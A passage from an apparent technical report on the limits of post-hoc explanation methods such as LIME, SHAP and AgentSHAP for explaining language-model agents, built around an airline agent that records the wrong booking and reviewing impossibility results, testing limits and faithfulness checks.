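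Exact calculation soon becomes impractical, because 20 features have more than a million subsets. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose approximation, samples subsets and fits a weighted linear model to the results, as LIME does. But LIME gives the most weight to copies that resemble the original, while Kernel SHAP favors those that keep almost all or almost none of its features. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that this difference strongly affects how the two methods divide non-linear effects among features.

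### How often methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods on four datasets. The methods disagreed more on text than on tabular data. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, the paper compared the 11 highest-scoring words from each method. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of those words had the same rank in both lists.

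This measure is strict, because a word that moves from third to fourth place counts as a disagreement. Rank correlations across all the words suggest less severe disagreement, at about 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and other methods and 0.2 to 0.4 for Kernel SHAP. But some disagreements went beyond small differences in rank. For a neural network that predicted criminal defendants' risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other.

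LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well on images, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Both methods scored the same ready-made regions of each picture, so they had far fewer features than if they had scored pixels. The gradient-based methods scored pixels and disagreed strongly, with a rank correlation of just 0.001 between two of them. This suggests that an explanation of the airline agent would be more stable if its features were whole records and messages instead of single words, although the experiments also differed in their methods and models.

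The methods can be expected to disagree because of how they work. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that Kernel SHAP is one case of a general recipe, in which a simple model approximates a complex one over a chosen set of altered inputs. Methods that alter or weight the inputs differently approximate different things. Two conflicting lists may both be correct by their own definitions, but at most one can answer the supervisor's question.

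People who use these methods have no agreed way to choose between them when they disagree. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into such disagreements. In a later survey, 86% of responses described arbitrary rules of thumb or no solution, but these came from only 14 people, who said they met the problem in their own work. When the researchers showed participants conflicting explanations, 32% of responses gave a match with the participant's intuition as a reason for preferring one. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations, whether or not they are faithful.

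### Unrealistic inputs

Agreement between methods doesn't prove accuracy either, because the methods may depend on the same unrealistic inputs. If the software deletes the June record but leaves the customer's request to cancel the June trip, the result is a conversation the airline agent would rarely encounter in practice. The agent might look up the booking again or report an error, and the May identifier would then appear less often. LIME or SHAP would treat that change as evidence about the original note, although some of it is only the agent's reaction to the missing record.

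*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) notes that altered inputs often differ greatly from a model's training data, and that models often give invalid outputs for them. This problem affects most explanation methods that alter inputs. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) includes SHAP among the methods whose explanations become unreliable for this reason.

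*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) explains that models trained on the same data can perform equally well on a test set and still disagree about inputs unlike that data. Two agents could therefore behave alike in every real conversation and receive different explanations if the method tests them on such inputs. The paper accepts that unusual inputs can help with debugging or checking robustness. They are much less useful to a supervisor who wants to know what happened in an ordinary conversation.

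One statistical remedy, proposed in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, is to alter numerical features in ways that keep the new values closer to the pattern of the real data. Another, proposed in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, is to calibrate the model, that is, adjust its stated confidence to match how often it is right, including on the altered inputs.

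A simpler remedy for the airline agent is to make only realistic changes, so that the conversation still makes sense. For example, the supervisor could reverse the order of the records, replace the May booking with one in July, or cut a stray remark about May.

### Random outputs

A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same input can lead to different notes. Shapley's guarantees assume that each v(S) is one fixed number. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, worked out what happens when v(S) varies.

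With two features, the scores are

φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})]

φ₂ = ½[v({2}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({1})].

When the two Shapley values are added, v({1}) and v({2}) cancel out, leaving v({1,2}) − v(∅), which is the change the values are supposed to explain. But if the software reruns the model every time it needs a value, the two results for v({1}) may differ and not cancel, so the scores may not add up to that change.

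Two other guarantees hold only in a weak form. A feature scores zero if adding it never changes the measured output, and two features score the same if their measured effects are always equal. Because of random variation, even a useless feature will seldom meet the first condition, so it will usually get a small nonzero score by chance.

The software can avoid the mismatch by storing the result for each combination of features and reusing it. This restores all three guarantees and, for ten features, reduces the model calls needed for the exact calculation from 10,240 to 1,024. But a stored result may be a fluke, and the scores will add up perfectly even if it is. Naudot and colleagues warn that the explanation can make a model seem less random than it is.

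Naudot and colleagues also consider running the model several times for each combination and averaging the results. This makes the scores steadier, but they do not add up exactly unless the results are stored. A sensible compromise would be to store the averages and report how much the individual runs varied. The study covered single replies from a language model. Results could vary more for a whole agent run because it contains many random steps.

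### Scoring an agent's tools

Shapley values can also measure the importance of an agent's tools. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) runs an agent on the same request with different subsets of its tools. The value of a subset is how similar the agent's answer with those tools is to its answer with all of them. AgentSHAP measures similarity by converting each answer to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and comparing the two lists.

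The method removes each tool once and then tests a random sample of the other subsets. At the paper's sampling rate of one half, eight tools take about 130 runs instead of 256. The number of runs still doubles with each added tool, so 20 tools would need more than 500,000. A larger agent therefore requires a much lower sampling rate, which makes its scores less exact.

Horovicz tested AgentSHAP with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on arithmetic, stock-price and encyclopedia questions.

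| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Three repeats on nine questions with three tools | Average similarity between the sets of scores was 0.945, where 1 is the maximum |
| Four irrelevant tools added | The expected tool scored 0.53 on average and the irrelevant ones 0.07 |
| Same test, ranking of tools | The expected tool came first for six of seven questions |
| Highest-scoring tool removed | Similarity to the original answer fell by 0.67 |
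| Lowest-scoring tool removed | Similarity fell by 0.05 |

These results show that the scores are fairly stable and can pick out an obviously relevant tool, but they are weaker evidence of faithfulness. The removal test, whose results Horovicz presents as confirmation that the scores reflect actual importance, uses the same similarity measure as the scores, and calculating the scores already involves removing each tool once. The questions were also easy, since each had one expected tool.

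The similarity measure also doesn't check whether an answer is correct. A tool that leads the agent to a wrong answer scores highly, because removing it changes the answer. The measure could miss the airline agent's error, because two messages confirming a cancellation would probably have almost the same embedding even if they named different bookings. A better value for that case would be whether the agent cancels only the June booking. The airline would have to run these tests on a simulated booking system to avoid cancelling real trips.

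Even with a perfect measure of success, the scores would describe what the tools could do in general. Suppose a task needs a calculator and either of two search tools, A and B. A set of tools has value 1 if it is enough for the task and 0 otherwise. For each order in which the tools can be added, the tool that makes the set sufficient gets the credit.

| Order in which tools join | Tool that completes the set |
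|---|---|
| Calculator, A, B | A |
| Calculator, B, A | B |
| A, calculator, B | Calculator |
| B, calculator, A | Calculator |
| A, B, calculator | Calculator |
| B, A, calculator | Calculator |

The calculator therefore scores 4/6 and each search tool 1/6. The scores are the same even if the agent used A and not B in the run, because B could have taken A's place. An investigator who read the scores as an account of the run would credit B with something it did not do. A designer could remove one search tool, but removing both because of their low scores would make the task impossible.

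If the calculation includes only the tools the agent used, the calculator and A score 1/2 each. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes a similar approach to systems in which several agents share a task. It calculates each agent's contribution from the original run alone. It uses a language model to infer which pieces of work led to which others, so errors in those inferences carry over into the scores.

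Zhu and colleagues make a broader objection to using SHAP on agents. An agent's parts depend on one another, so most combinations of them either make no sense or fail trivially. For example, the airline agent can't find any booking without its lookup tool. SHAP scores can still be calculated by giving every failed combination a value of 0, but the lookup tool then gets a high score because the task is impossible without it. That score doesn't explain why the agent chose the wrong booking.

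Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limitation in *SkillShapley*, which scores the individual steps in an agent's written instructions. They tested every subset of steps in three sets of instructions with 9, 10 and 11 steps, which meant trying 3,584 versions on three test cases each, or more than 10,000 runs. Removing the steps with the highest Shapley values lowered the success rate faster than removing the steps that simpler methods ranked highest. One such method, which drops a single step at a time, also left many steps tied.

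This counts in favour of Shapley values, because the measure was task success rather than similarity to an earlier answer. However, Liu and colleagues took the success rates from the same runs that produced the scores, so they did not test the rankings on new cases. They also propose a sampling method that limits the number of versions to between 243 and 363, depending on the number of steps.

### What the methods are good for

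These methods work on closed models and can require little computation. In 2016, LIME took less than three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction by a random forest, and about ten minutes for an image-recognition network. Explaining an agent takes more computation because every altered input requires a call to a language model. The supervisor can reduce the computation by rerunning only the step that produced the note instead of the whole conversation.

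The methods can also reveal problems that people would otherwise miss. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photos in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Some of this large change may have come from a second look, since the study had no comparison group that looked at the photos for longer without explanations.

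In another of their experiments, people with no training in machine learning improved a text classifier by marking which of the words LIME listed as important were unrelated to the topic. The researchers then retrained the classifier without those words. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes in total for each version of the classifier, it performed much better on web pages from outside its original data.

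In both experiments, the explanation suggested a cause that people could check by other means. The supervisor can likewise use LIME or SHAP to generate hypotheses about the note. It makes sense to repeat the calculation with a different kernel width or baseline and first test the features that stay near the top. If one of them is the last record fetched, the supervisor can reverse the order of the records and run the step a few dozen times in each order. If the May identifier turns up much less often when the June record comes last, the order affects the note, whatever settings produced the original scores.

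## What a correctly computed explanation can establish

Suppose the software that explains the airline agent's note draws enough samples, uses a sensible baseline and gets the arithmetic right. The explanation is then a true statement about one output, but people usually want more from it. A developer who learns that the last record fetched had the most influence on the note will expect the same in the next conversation. A customer who learns that a late filing date counted against a refund claim will expect an earlier date to help. Both are drawing conclusions about inputs the explanation did not cover, and for complex models those conclusions often don't follow.

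### What an explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, treat an explanation as evidence that narrows down what the model might be. They imagine a person who does not know the model, f, but knows that it belongs to some class of functions, F, such as decision trees or smooth functions. The person sees the model's prediction for one input, x₀. This leaves only the functions that make the same prediction:

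F_predict = {g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀)}.

The person then sees the explanation, E(f, x₀). This leaves only the functions that would also have received the same explanation:

F_explain = {g in F_predict : E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀)}.

Nearly every explanation rules out some functions, but ruling them out may be useless. For example, a decision tree's output is constant except where it jumps between values, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A zero gradient at x₀ excludes only the trees that jump exactly at x₀. For each of these, another tree with the jump moved very slightly makes the same predictions on any random sample of data.

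Günther and colleagues therefore ask whether an explanation rules out patterns of behaviour. They take a random sample of other inputs and consider every pattern of outputs that the functions in F_predict could produce on it. The explanation is informative if, at some sample size, there is some chance that at least one of these patterns is impossible for every function in F_explain, and uninformative otherwise.

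An explanation can be faithful without being informative. For example, one that only repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but rules out no further possibilities about the model. How informative an explanation is also depends on what the person already knows. The gradient of a linear function, together with one prediction, determines the whole function, so the gradient is very informative to someone who knows only that the model is linear but useless to someone who already knew the gradient.

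### Results for four kinds of explanation

Besides gradients and SHAP, Günther and colleagues study anchors and counterfactual explanations. An anchor is a rule that the input satisfies, such as "the fare was above $300 and the customer booked less than a week ago". Its precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same decision as the original, and a perfect anchor has 100% precision. A counterfactual explanation is another input that gets a different decision. A strong one is the closest such input to the original, while a weak one can be any such input.

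| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with a limit on the size of the gradient | Functions with limits on both the size of the gradient and how fast it changes |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees with a known maximum depth |
| Imperfect anchor | Trees of any depth | Trees with a known maximum depth |
| Perfect anchor | | Trees of any depth |
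| Weak counterfactual | Trees of any depth, differentiable functions | Trees with a known maximum depth |
| Strong counterfactual | | Trees of any depth, differentiable functions |

The proofs of the negative results work by changing a function only where there are no sampled inputs. For gradients, the change is confined to a tiny ball around x₀ that contains none of the sample. The changed function has the gradient at x₀ that the explanation reported, and it is the same as the original outside the ball. This works even for functions that stay extremely close to a straight line, because tiny ripples can produce any slope at x₀ without noticeably changing the outputs.

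SHAP depends on more of the model than a gradient does. In the version that draws missing features independently, it depends on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. If the features are continuous, a random sample will almost never include such an input. A deep enough tree can therefore produce any outputs on the sample and still have the same SHAP values at x₀. The same holds for additive models, where each feature makes a separate contribution, if those contributions can be trees of any depth. SHAP recovers the contributions at x₀ exactly, but they don't reveal the contributions at other inputs.

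Perfect anchors and strong counterfactuals avoid the problem because they describe a whole region. If the nearest refused claim is 0.5 away, the model approves every claim closer than that. In practice, though, counterfactual software uses a heuristic search and does not prove that it has found the nearest counterfactual. Anchor software usually estimates precision from a sample, which can miss exceptions.

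Collecting more explanations of the same kind does not help. Günther and colleagues extend the negative results to any finite number of explanations, provided that the anchors do not overlap. A function from a rich class can satisfy each explanation in a tiny part of the input space and behave arbitrarily elsewhere. A follow-up question can therefore support a firm conclusion about other inputs only if it adds a different kind of information.

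### How far one gradient reaches

Suppose the airline also has a small model that scores refund claims from a few numerical features and approves those that score above 0. One claim scores 0.6, and the gradient there has size 1, so the score initially falls at a rate of at most 1 per unit of distance as the features change. That rate can increase farther from the claim, so it doesn't guarantee that the model would still approve the claim after every change smaller than 0.6.

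The gradient alone doesn't support that conclusion, or any other conclusion about a different claim. Let x be the change in one feature, and suppose the score is 0.6 + x − 10,000x². At x = 0 the score is 0.6 and the slope is 1, as the explanation reported. At x = 0.01 the score is −0.39 and the model refuses the claim, although extrapolating from the slope gives a score of 0.61. With a large enough number in place of 10,000, the model would refuse claims arbitrarily close to the original.

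Now suppose someone has established that the gradient can change by at most 2 per unit of distance. An inequality in the proofs by Günther and colleagues then gives the lowest possible score at a distance r from the claim:

0.6 − r − ½ · 2 · r² = 0.6 − r − r².

The term r is the drop that the gradient predicts in the worst direction, and r² is the most that changes in the gradient can add to it. The result stays above 0 until r reaches (−1 + √3.4)/2, or about 0.42, so the model approves every claim within that distance.

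This guarantee needs the gradient because, if scores can take any value, the limit of 2 doesn't determine how steeply the score initially falls. The limit only has to hold near the claim. Günther and colleagues show that a gradient becomes informative when it comes with a radius and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. But someone has to establish the limit separately, because it can't be calculated from the gradient at one point.

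### Attribution scores and random guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether someone can use attribution scores to decide between two possible behaviours, such as whether raising a feature would increase or decrease the output.

Their main theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness means that the feature scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of baseline inputs. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate contributions from its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's contribution.

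A small example shows how such scores can mislead. Suppose a model has a single feature, x, which is spread evenly between −1 and 1 in the baseline data. Completeness then fixes the score as the output minus the average output. Compare these two models at x = 0.5:

- f(x) = x
- g(x) = 1 − x if x is at least 0, and 1 + 3x if x is below 0

Both models output 0.5 and have an average output of 0, so the feature scores 0.5 in each. But a small increase in x raises the output of f and lowers the output of g, so a customer who took the positive score as advice to increase x would be right only about f.

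Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any two local behaviours that a person might want to tell apart. The model class has to include simple piecewise linear functions, which ordinary neural networks can represent, and some baseline data must lie outside the neighbourhood in question. Any test based on the scores then satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity is the test's guaranteed chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is its guaranteed chance of correctly reporting that a behaviour is absent. If the sensitivity is 90%, the specificity is at most 10%. Someone who ignored the model and answered "present" at random 90% of the time would do just as well. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero as proof that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the outcome,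 a conclusion the scores alone can't support.

These are worst-case results, but Bilodeau and colleagues give reason to doubt that pairs like f and g are rare in practice. They studied simple one-feature models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. For the baselines they considered, the sign of the attribution score disagreed with the direction of the model's slope in 25% to 50% of cases.

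They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether attribution scores could predict the direction of a feature's effect on the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some tabular data, probably because both depend only on the model's behavior near the input, but no method did well on images. The image tests scored single pixels, so they are weaker evidence about larger features such as the whole records in the airline agent's input.

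### Two agents that agree on every test

If two agents of any kind respond identically to every query a model-agnostic method makes, the method has no basis for explaining them differently, even if they behave differently on other inputs.

Two airline agents could handle every test conversation in the same way even though one copies the wrong identifier whenever a customer has more than five bookings. This could happen if no test customer has that many. LIME, SHAP and AgentSHAP could not distinguish the two agents using those tests. Two agents could even give the same answer to every possible input through different mechanisms, and no number of queries would reveal that the mechanisms differ.

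Engineers have long known this problem from testing simpler machines. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) explains that no finite set of tests can prove that a machine meets its specification. If the longest test has N steps, a faulty machine could behave correctly for N steps and then fail. A combination lock similarly does nothing unusual until someone enters the right sequence.

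Testers can get a guarantee if they know the maximum number of internal states the machine can have. But the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of states beyond those in the specification, and a single extra yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. Vaandrager and Melse prove that some standard test suites also catch faults in much larger machines if every unexpected state is within a few steps of a known one. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs has to assume that this condition holds, which would be risky for a language-model agent because its behaviour can depend on every word of a long conversation.

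Random testing can still find fairly common behaviour. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates that if a behaviour occurs in a fraction ε of test cases, it takes about ln(1/η)/ε random cases to see it at least once with probability 1 − η. For a fault that affects one conversation in 1,000, about 3,000 conversations give a 95% chance of seeing it. Using earlier results to choose each test doesn't help much if those results don't indicate where the fault lies.

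### How well the proofs fit real agents

Günther and colleagues limit their results to tabular data and leave text and language models to future research. Bilodeau and colleagues assume continuous features, but expect the same proofs to work for discrete features that can take more than a few values. Neither paper proves anything directly about an agent that reads a conversation and calls tools. The argument from identical answers applies to such an agent, but it shows only that a difference could exist and gives no reason to think one is likely.

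The proofs also allow models of any complexity, whereas a real model has a fixed number of weights. In principle that makes its class smaller, but the positive results show that this can make little practical difference. A tree of depth 20 has at most 1,048,576 leaves, each with one output. In the proof for weak counterfactuals, the explanation uses up one leaf, so the tree can fit 1,048,574 other inputs instead of 1,048,575. The explanation is therefore informative by the definition, but a customer could not use that information.

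A better objection is that training may produce much smoother models than the ones in the proofs. The success of LIME and gradients on some tabular data supports this, since neither could have worked if the networks had changed direction sharply around every input. But the results are uneven, and users can't tell from an explanation whether it comes from a case where the method works, so they can't assume smoothness.

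Smoothness would even be a defect in some of an agent's decisions. If one character of a booking identifier changes, the correct tool call changes completely. An airline would want its agent to be highly sensitive to identifiers but not to how a customer words a request, so a single limit on how fast outputs can change would not describe good behaviour.

Günther and colleagues accept post-hoc explanations as heuristics for debugging and exploring data, where a wrong lead does little harm. They are concerned about legal and safety-critical decisions, where people expect to be able to rely on what they infer. They also leave open whether many explanations together could make some conclusions highly probable, since their framework covers only what a reader can exclude with certainty.

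### Limits on smoothness

The refund example needed a limit on how fast the gradient changes. A limit on how fast the output changes, called a Lipschitz bound, can help with other explanations. If a refused claim has a score of −0.3 and the score can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, the model also refuses every claim within 0.3 of it. Günther and colleagues show that such a bound makes weak counterfactuals informative if the explanation includes the score.

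The same kind of bound makes direct testing reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a model that has 10 features and whose output can change by at most 1 per unit of distance. If changing the features by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, about 20,000 random queries will detect this at least 90% of the time, and the test never gives a false alarm. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Their formula gives 5 queries for one feature, and at the same rate of growth 20 features would need about 200 million. The bound doesn't make SHAP reliable, because some pairs of models that satisfy it have the same SHAP scores but opposite behaviour.

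Nobody can currently supply a useful bound of this kind for a capable language model. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the standard attention mechanism has no such bound. Researchers have designed modified versions that do. *BlockCert* (2025), which certifies simplified copies of a model's components, has to assume that the components of real models are smooth because it cannot prove it.

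*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) enforced the bound during training on a model with 145 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. With a bound below 10, the model reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. For a score of 0.6, that bound would guarantee that the decision stays the same only within a distance of 6 × 10⁻²⁶⁵.

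The real model was probably far smoother than this. Newhouse and colleagues found that its internal activations peaked at 160, far below the worst case, on a batch of 393,000 tokens. But that measurement does not limit what the model could do with other text.

### Guarantees from probabilities and samples

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) shows how to prove bounds on the probability that a language model's response to a single prompt will pass an automatic check. The program uses the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token. It explores the possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and checks each response once it is complete. Suppose responses with a total probability of 70% have passed, 5% have failed and 25% remain unexplored. The true probability of passing must then be between 70% and 95%.

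For the airline agent, the prompt would be everything the model had read before writing the note, and the checker would look for the June identifier. The supervisor would get firm bounds on the probability that the model would write the correct note in that exact situation. Wadhwa and colleagues ran the method on open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, so it works at a realistic scale. But an airline that rents a closed model may not have access to the token probabilities the method needs. The result also covers only one of the many responses in a run, and it is only as reliable as the checker.

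The supervisor has to sample other conversations to learn about them. *Lumos* (2025) describes the usual procedure for certifying a language-model system. The tester draws prompts independently from a stated distribution, counts how often the system behaves as required, and calculates a confidence interval for the true rate. This procedure works for models of any complexity.

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to explanations. The method keeps the features that an explanation ranks highest, adds back a few others at random and measures how often the prediction stays the same. In one example, LIME picked out the parts of a photo that led a model to recognize a loggerhead turtle. Adding back three more parts changed the prediction to a coral reef.

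The number of samples they need depends only on the precision and confidence they want:

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Here ε is the margin of error and 1 − δ is the confidence. Estimating to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 738 samples. If the prediction stays the same in all of 299 samples, that is enough to conclude with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the possible additions would change it. Jin and colleagues can therefore certify how often an explanation holds up, but not that it always will.

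These formulas also work for realistic changes to a conversation. If LIME suggests that the agent copies the identifier of the last record it fetched, the supervisor can draw 738 typical conversations in which the agent fetches the correct record last, and rerun the note-writing step once in each. With 95% confidence, the share of wrong notes will be within 5 percentage points of the true rate. This guarantee comes from the reruns and doesn't depend on LIME.

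The guarantee applies only to conversations like those in the sample. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that was tested in little snow but whose owner lives where it snows constantly. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) derives guarantees for models that check other models' responses, which hold only if the weights, the system prompt, the method of choosing each word and the mix of prompts stay the same. If the airline rewrites its agent's instructions or switches to a new model, the supervisor has to run the sample again.

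## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

The supervisor can check one LIME explanation of the airline agent's note by rerunning that step. But if the airline wants to use the same software for every future error, it needs to know how often the software's explanations are right. Researchers test this indirectly in several ways.

| Test | What a failure shows | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
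| Delete the features that the explanation ranks highest | The ranking is wrong, or other features can do the same job | The output responds to those features under this kind of deletion |
| Randomize the model's weights and explain it again | An unchanged explanation does not depend on what the model learned | The explanation depends on the weights, but may still misdescribe the model |
| Train a model to rely on a planted cue | The method misses a cause that is certainly there | The method can find causes of that kind |
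| Change the situation realistically, such as by moving an object in a game | The conclusion people drew from the explanation does not hold in general | The conclusion has survived one attempt to refute it |
| Ask people to predict the agent's behaviour from the explanation | The explanation does not help these people with this question | The explanation helps them, whether or not it is faithful |

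### Deleting the features called important

The deletion test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's confidence in its original output falls. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the usual names for two versions of this test. Comprehensiveness is the fall after removing the top features, and sufficiency is the fall after removing everything else. A good explanation should score high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency. For images, researchers often remove or restore pixels gradually, in order of importance, and plot the model's confidence. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) describes these deletion and insertion curves as common practice.

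Such tests can disagree even when every measurement is exact. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example with four features. The model's confidence, scaled to a probability, is 100% when all four are present. Deleting only feature 1 lowers it by 60 percentage points, while deleting only feature 2, 3 or 4 lowers it by 15, 10 or 5 points, respectively. Three explanations each rank a different pair of features highest.

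| Top features | Confidence with only these | Confidence without these |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 5% | 30% |
| 2 and 3 | 35% | 25% |
| 3 and 4 | 30% | 5% |

The explanation that ranks features 2 and 3 highest does best on sufficiency, because keeping those two features preserves the most confidence. The one that ranks features 3 and 4 highest does best on comprehensiveness, because deleting those two removes the most confidence. Another test, called infidelity, measures how well the attribution scores predict the effect of each change. If each change deletes a single feature, the explanation that ranks features 1 and 2 highest does best, because its scores exactly match the effects of the four deletions.

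Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of these is the one correct test, because a list of important features can mean that the output depends on those features or that they are enough to produce it. The right test depends on how people will use the list. A supervisor who wants to fix the airline agent needs to know what the error depends on, so comprehensiveness is the better test. Shanklin and colleagues also examined a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo, a US bank, proposed for selecting the reasons to give people refused credit. They concluded that the legal setting justifies some of the researchers' choices about what to measure but does not settle others.

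The result of a deletion test also depends on what replaces the deleted feature. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) used deletion to rank more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photos. The ranking changed greatly depending on whether they replaced pixels with zeros, an average value, noise or something else.

They proved that this happens even with linear models. Suppose the output is 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 5, so an explanation scores better on this test if it ranks x₂ first. If the test instead adds noise of the same size to either feature, noise in x₁ changes the output three times as much as noise in x₂, so an explanation scores better if it ranks x₁ first.

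Like LIME and SHAP, deletion creates unusual inputs. Every standard replacement that Picard and colleagues tried either left information in the image or made the image unlike normal ones. Insertion gave steadier rankings, but 80% of its score came from highly unusual images. The researchers designed a replacement image that produces almost no activity in one of the model's last layers, which improved the trade-off between removing information and keeping the image normal. Making this replacement requires access to the model's internals, so an airline that rents a closed model could not make one.

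Some methods score well or badly for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. One test checks whether the attribution scores add up to the change in output, and SHAP passes it by construction. In tests on language models, one method's scores may cause more information to be removed than another's. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for the expected loss. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) adds that insertion and deletion tests measure how the output responds to one sequence of changes, which can leave the model's internal computation unexamined.

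Swapping the last record for another plausible one, instead of deleting it, avoids some of these problems. But even if the swap has no effect, the record could still have mattered, because the May identifier might also appear in an earlier message and the agent could copy it from there.

### Randomizing the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, neither of which deletes anything. In the first, they randomized the weights of trained image classifiers layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks memorized answers unrelated to what the images showed, and compared their maps with those of normally trained networks.

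Maps based on plain gradients changed substantially when the weights were randomized, as faithful explanations should. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as it passes them back through the network, produced almost the same maps as before. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using any model. A neat outline of a bird could therefore mislead a developer into thinking the model recognized the bird by its shape, when a network with random weights would produce nearly the same outline.

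Some results depended on how the researchers compared the maps. With Integrated Gradients, the bird was still visible after they had randomized several layers, so someone looking only at the shape would have missed how much the map had changed. The positive and negative scores no longer matched the originals, and the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as randomization began.

Adebayo and colleagues presented the tests as sanity checks to run before using an explanation method. An airline cannot randomize a closed model, but it can apply the method to two models that behave differently in the same conversation. If the explanations are the same, they cannot account for the difference in behavior.

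### Planting a known cause

Researchers can also test an explanation method on a model they have trained to rely on a known cue. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photos of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it to other images changed the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time.

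When an image contained the tag or the stripes, attribution maps highlighted the cue for models that relied on it. The maps did not reliably reveal the blur, even though the researchers knew where it was. They also highlighted the tag for models that ignored it. On hand X-rays, the maps' similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag (1 means identical) was 0.65 to 0.81 for models that used the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for models that did not. On dog photos, plain gradients came closer to the ideal map for models that ignored the tag (0.76) than for models that used it (0.71). A map that highlights a suspicious object is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that object.

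An airline could run this test by adding a line to its agent's instructions that makes the agent choose the last record it fetched, then checking whether the software finds that line. Researchers also use planted hints to test chains of thought. But software that passes such a test might still miss a different kind of cause, such as a customer's spelling.

### Causes that nobody suspects

A developer looking for an unknown cue may have only images that do not contain it. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues imitated this situation by using images without the cue to compare maps from models that relied on it with maps from models that did not. They concluded that the maps did not reveal the cue.

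The published figures are less clear. For the tag, the similarity between the two sets of maps was 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods, which is roughly what the paper classes as weak similarity. So the maps did differ, but maps from two normal models might differ just as much, and a developer could not treat a difference alone as a warning.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, showed that this measure is hard to interpret. On a simple task, maps of noise scored 0.996 and ideal maps 0.991. They proposed training a classifier to tell from an explanation whether the model behind it relies on a cue. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not, and held back 30 of each for the final test.

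On small images of simple shapes, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time when it used attribution maps, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right 80% to 89% of the time when it used lists of the most influential training examples. With attribution maps, it was 84% to 90% accurate even for images that belonged to the affected class but lacked the cue.

Explanations can therefore contain information about a cue that is not in the image, though Cardozo and colleagues note that people often cannot see it. Their classifier had an advantage over a developer because it learned from labelled examples of models with that cue. The experiment does not show that anyone could find a cue without such examples.

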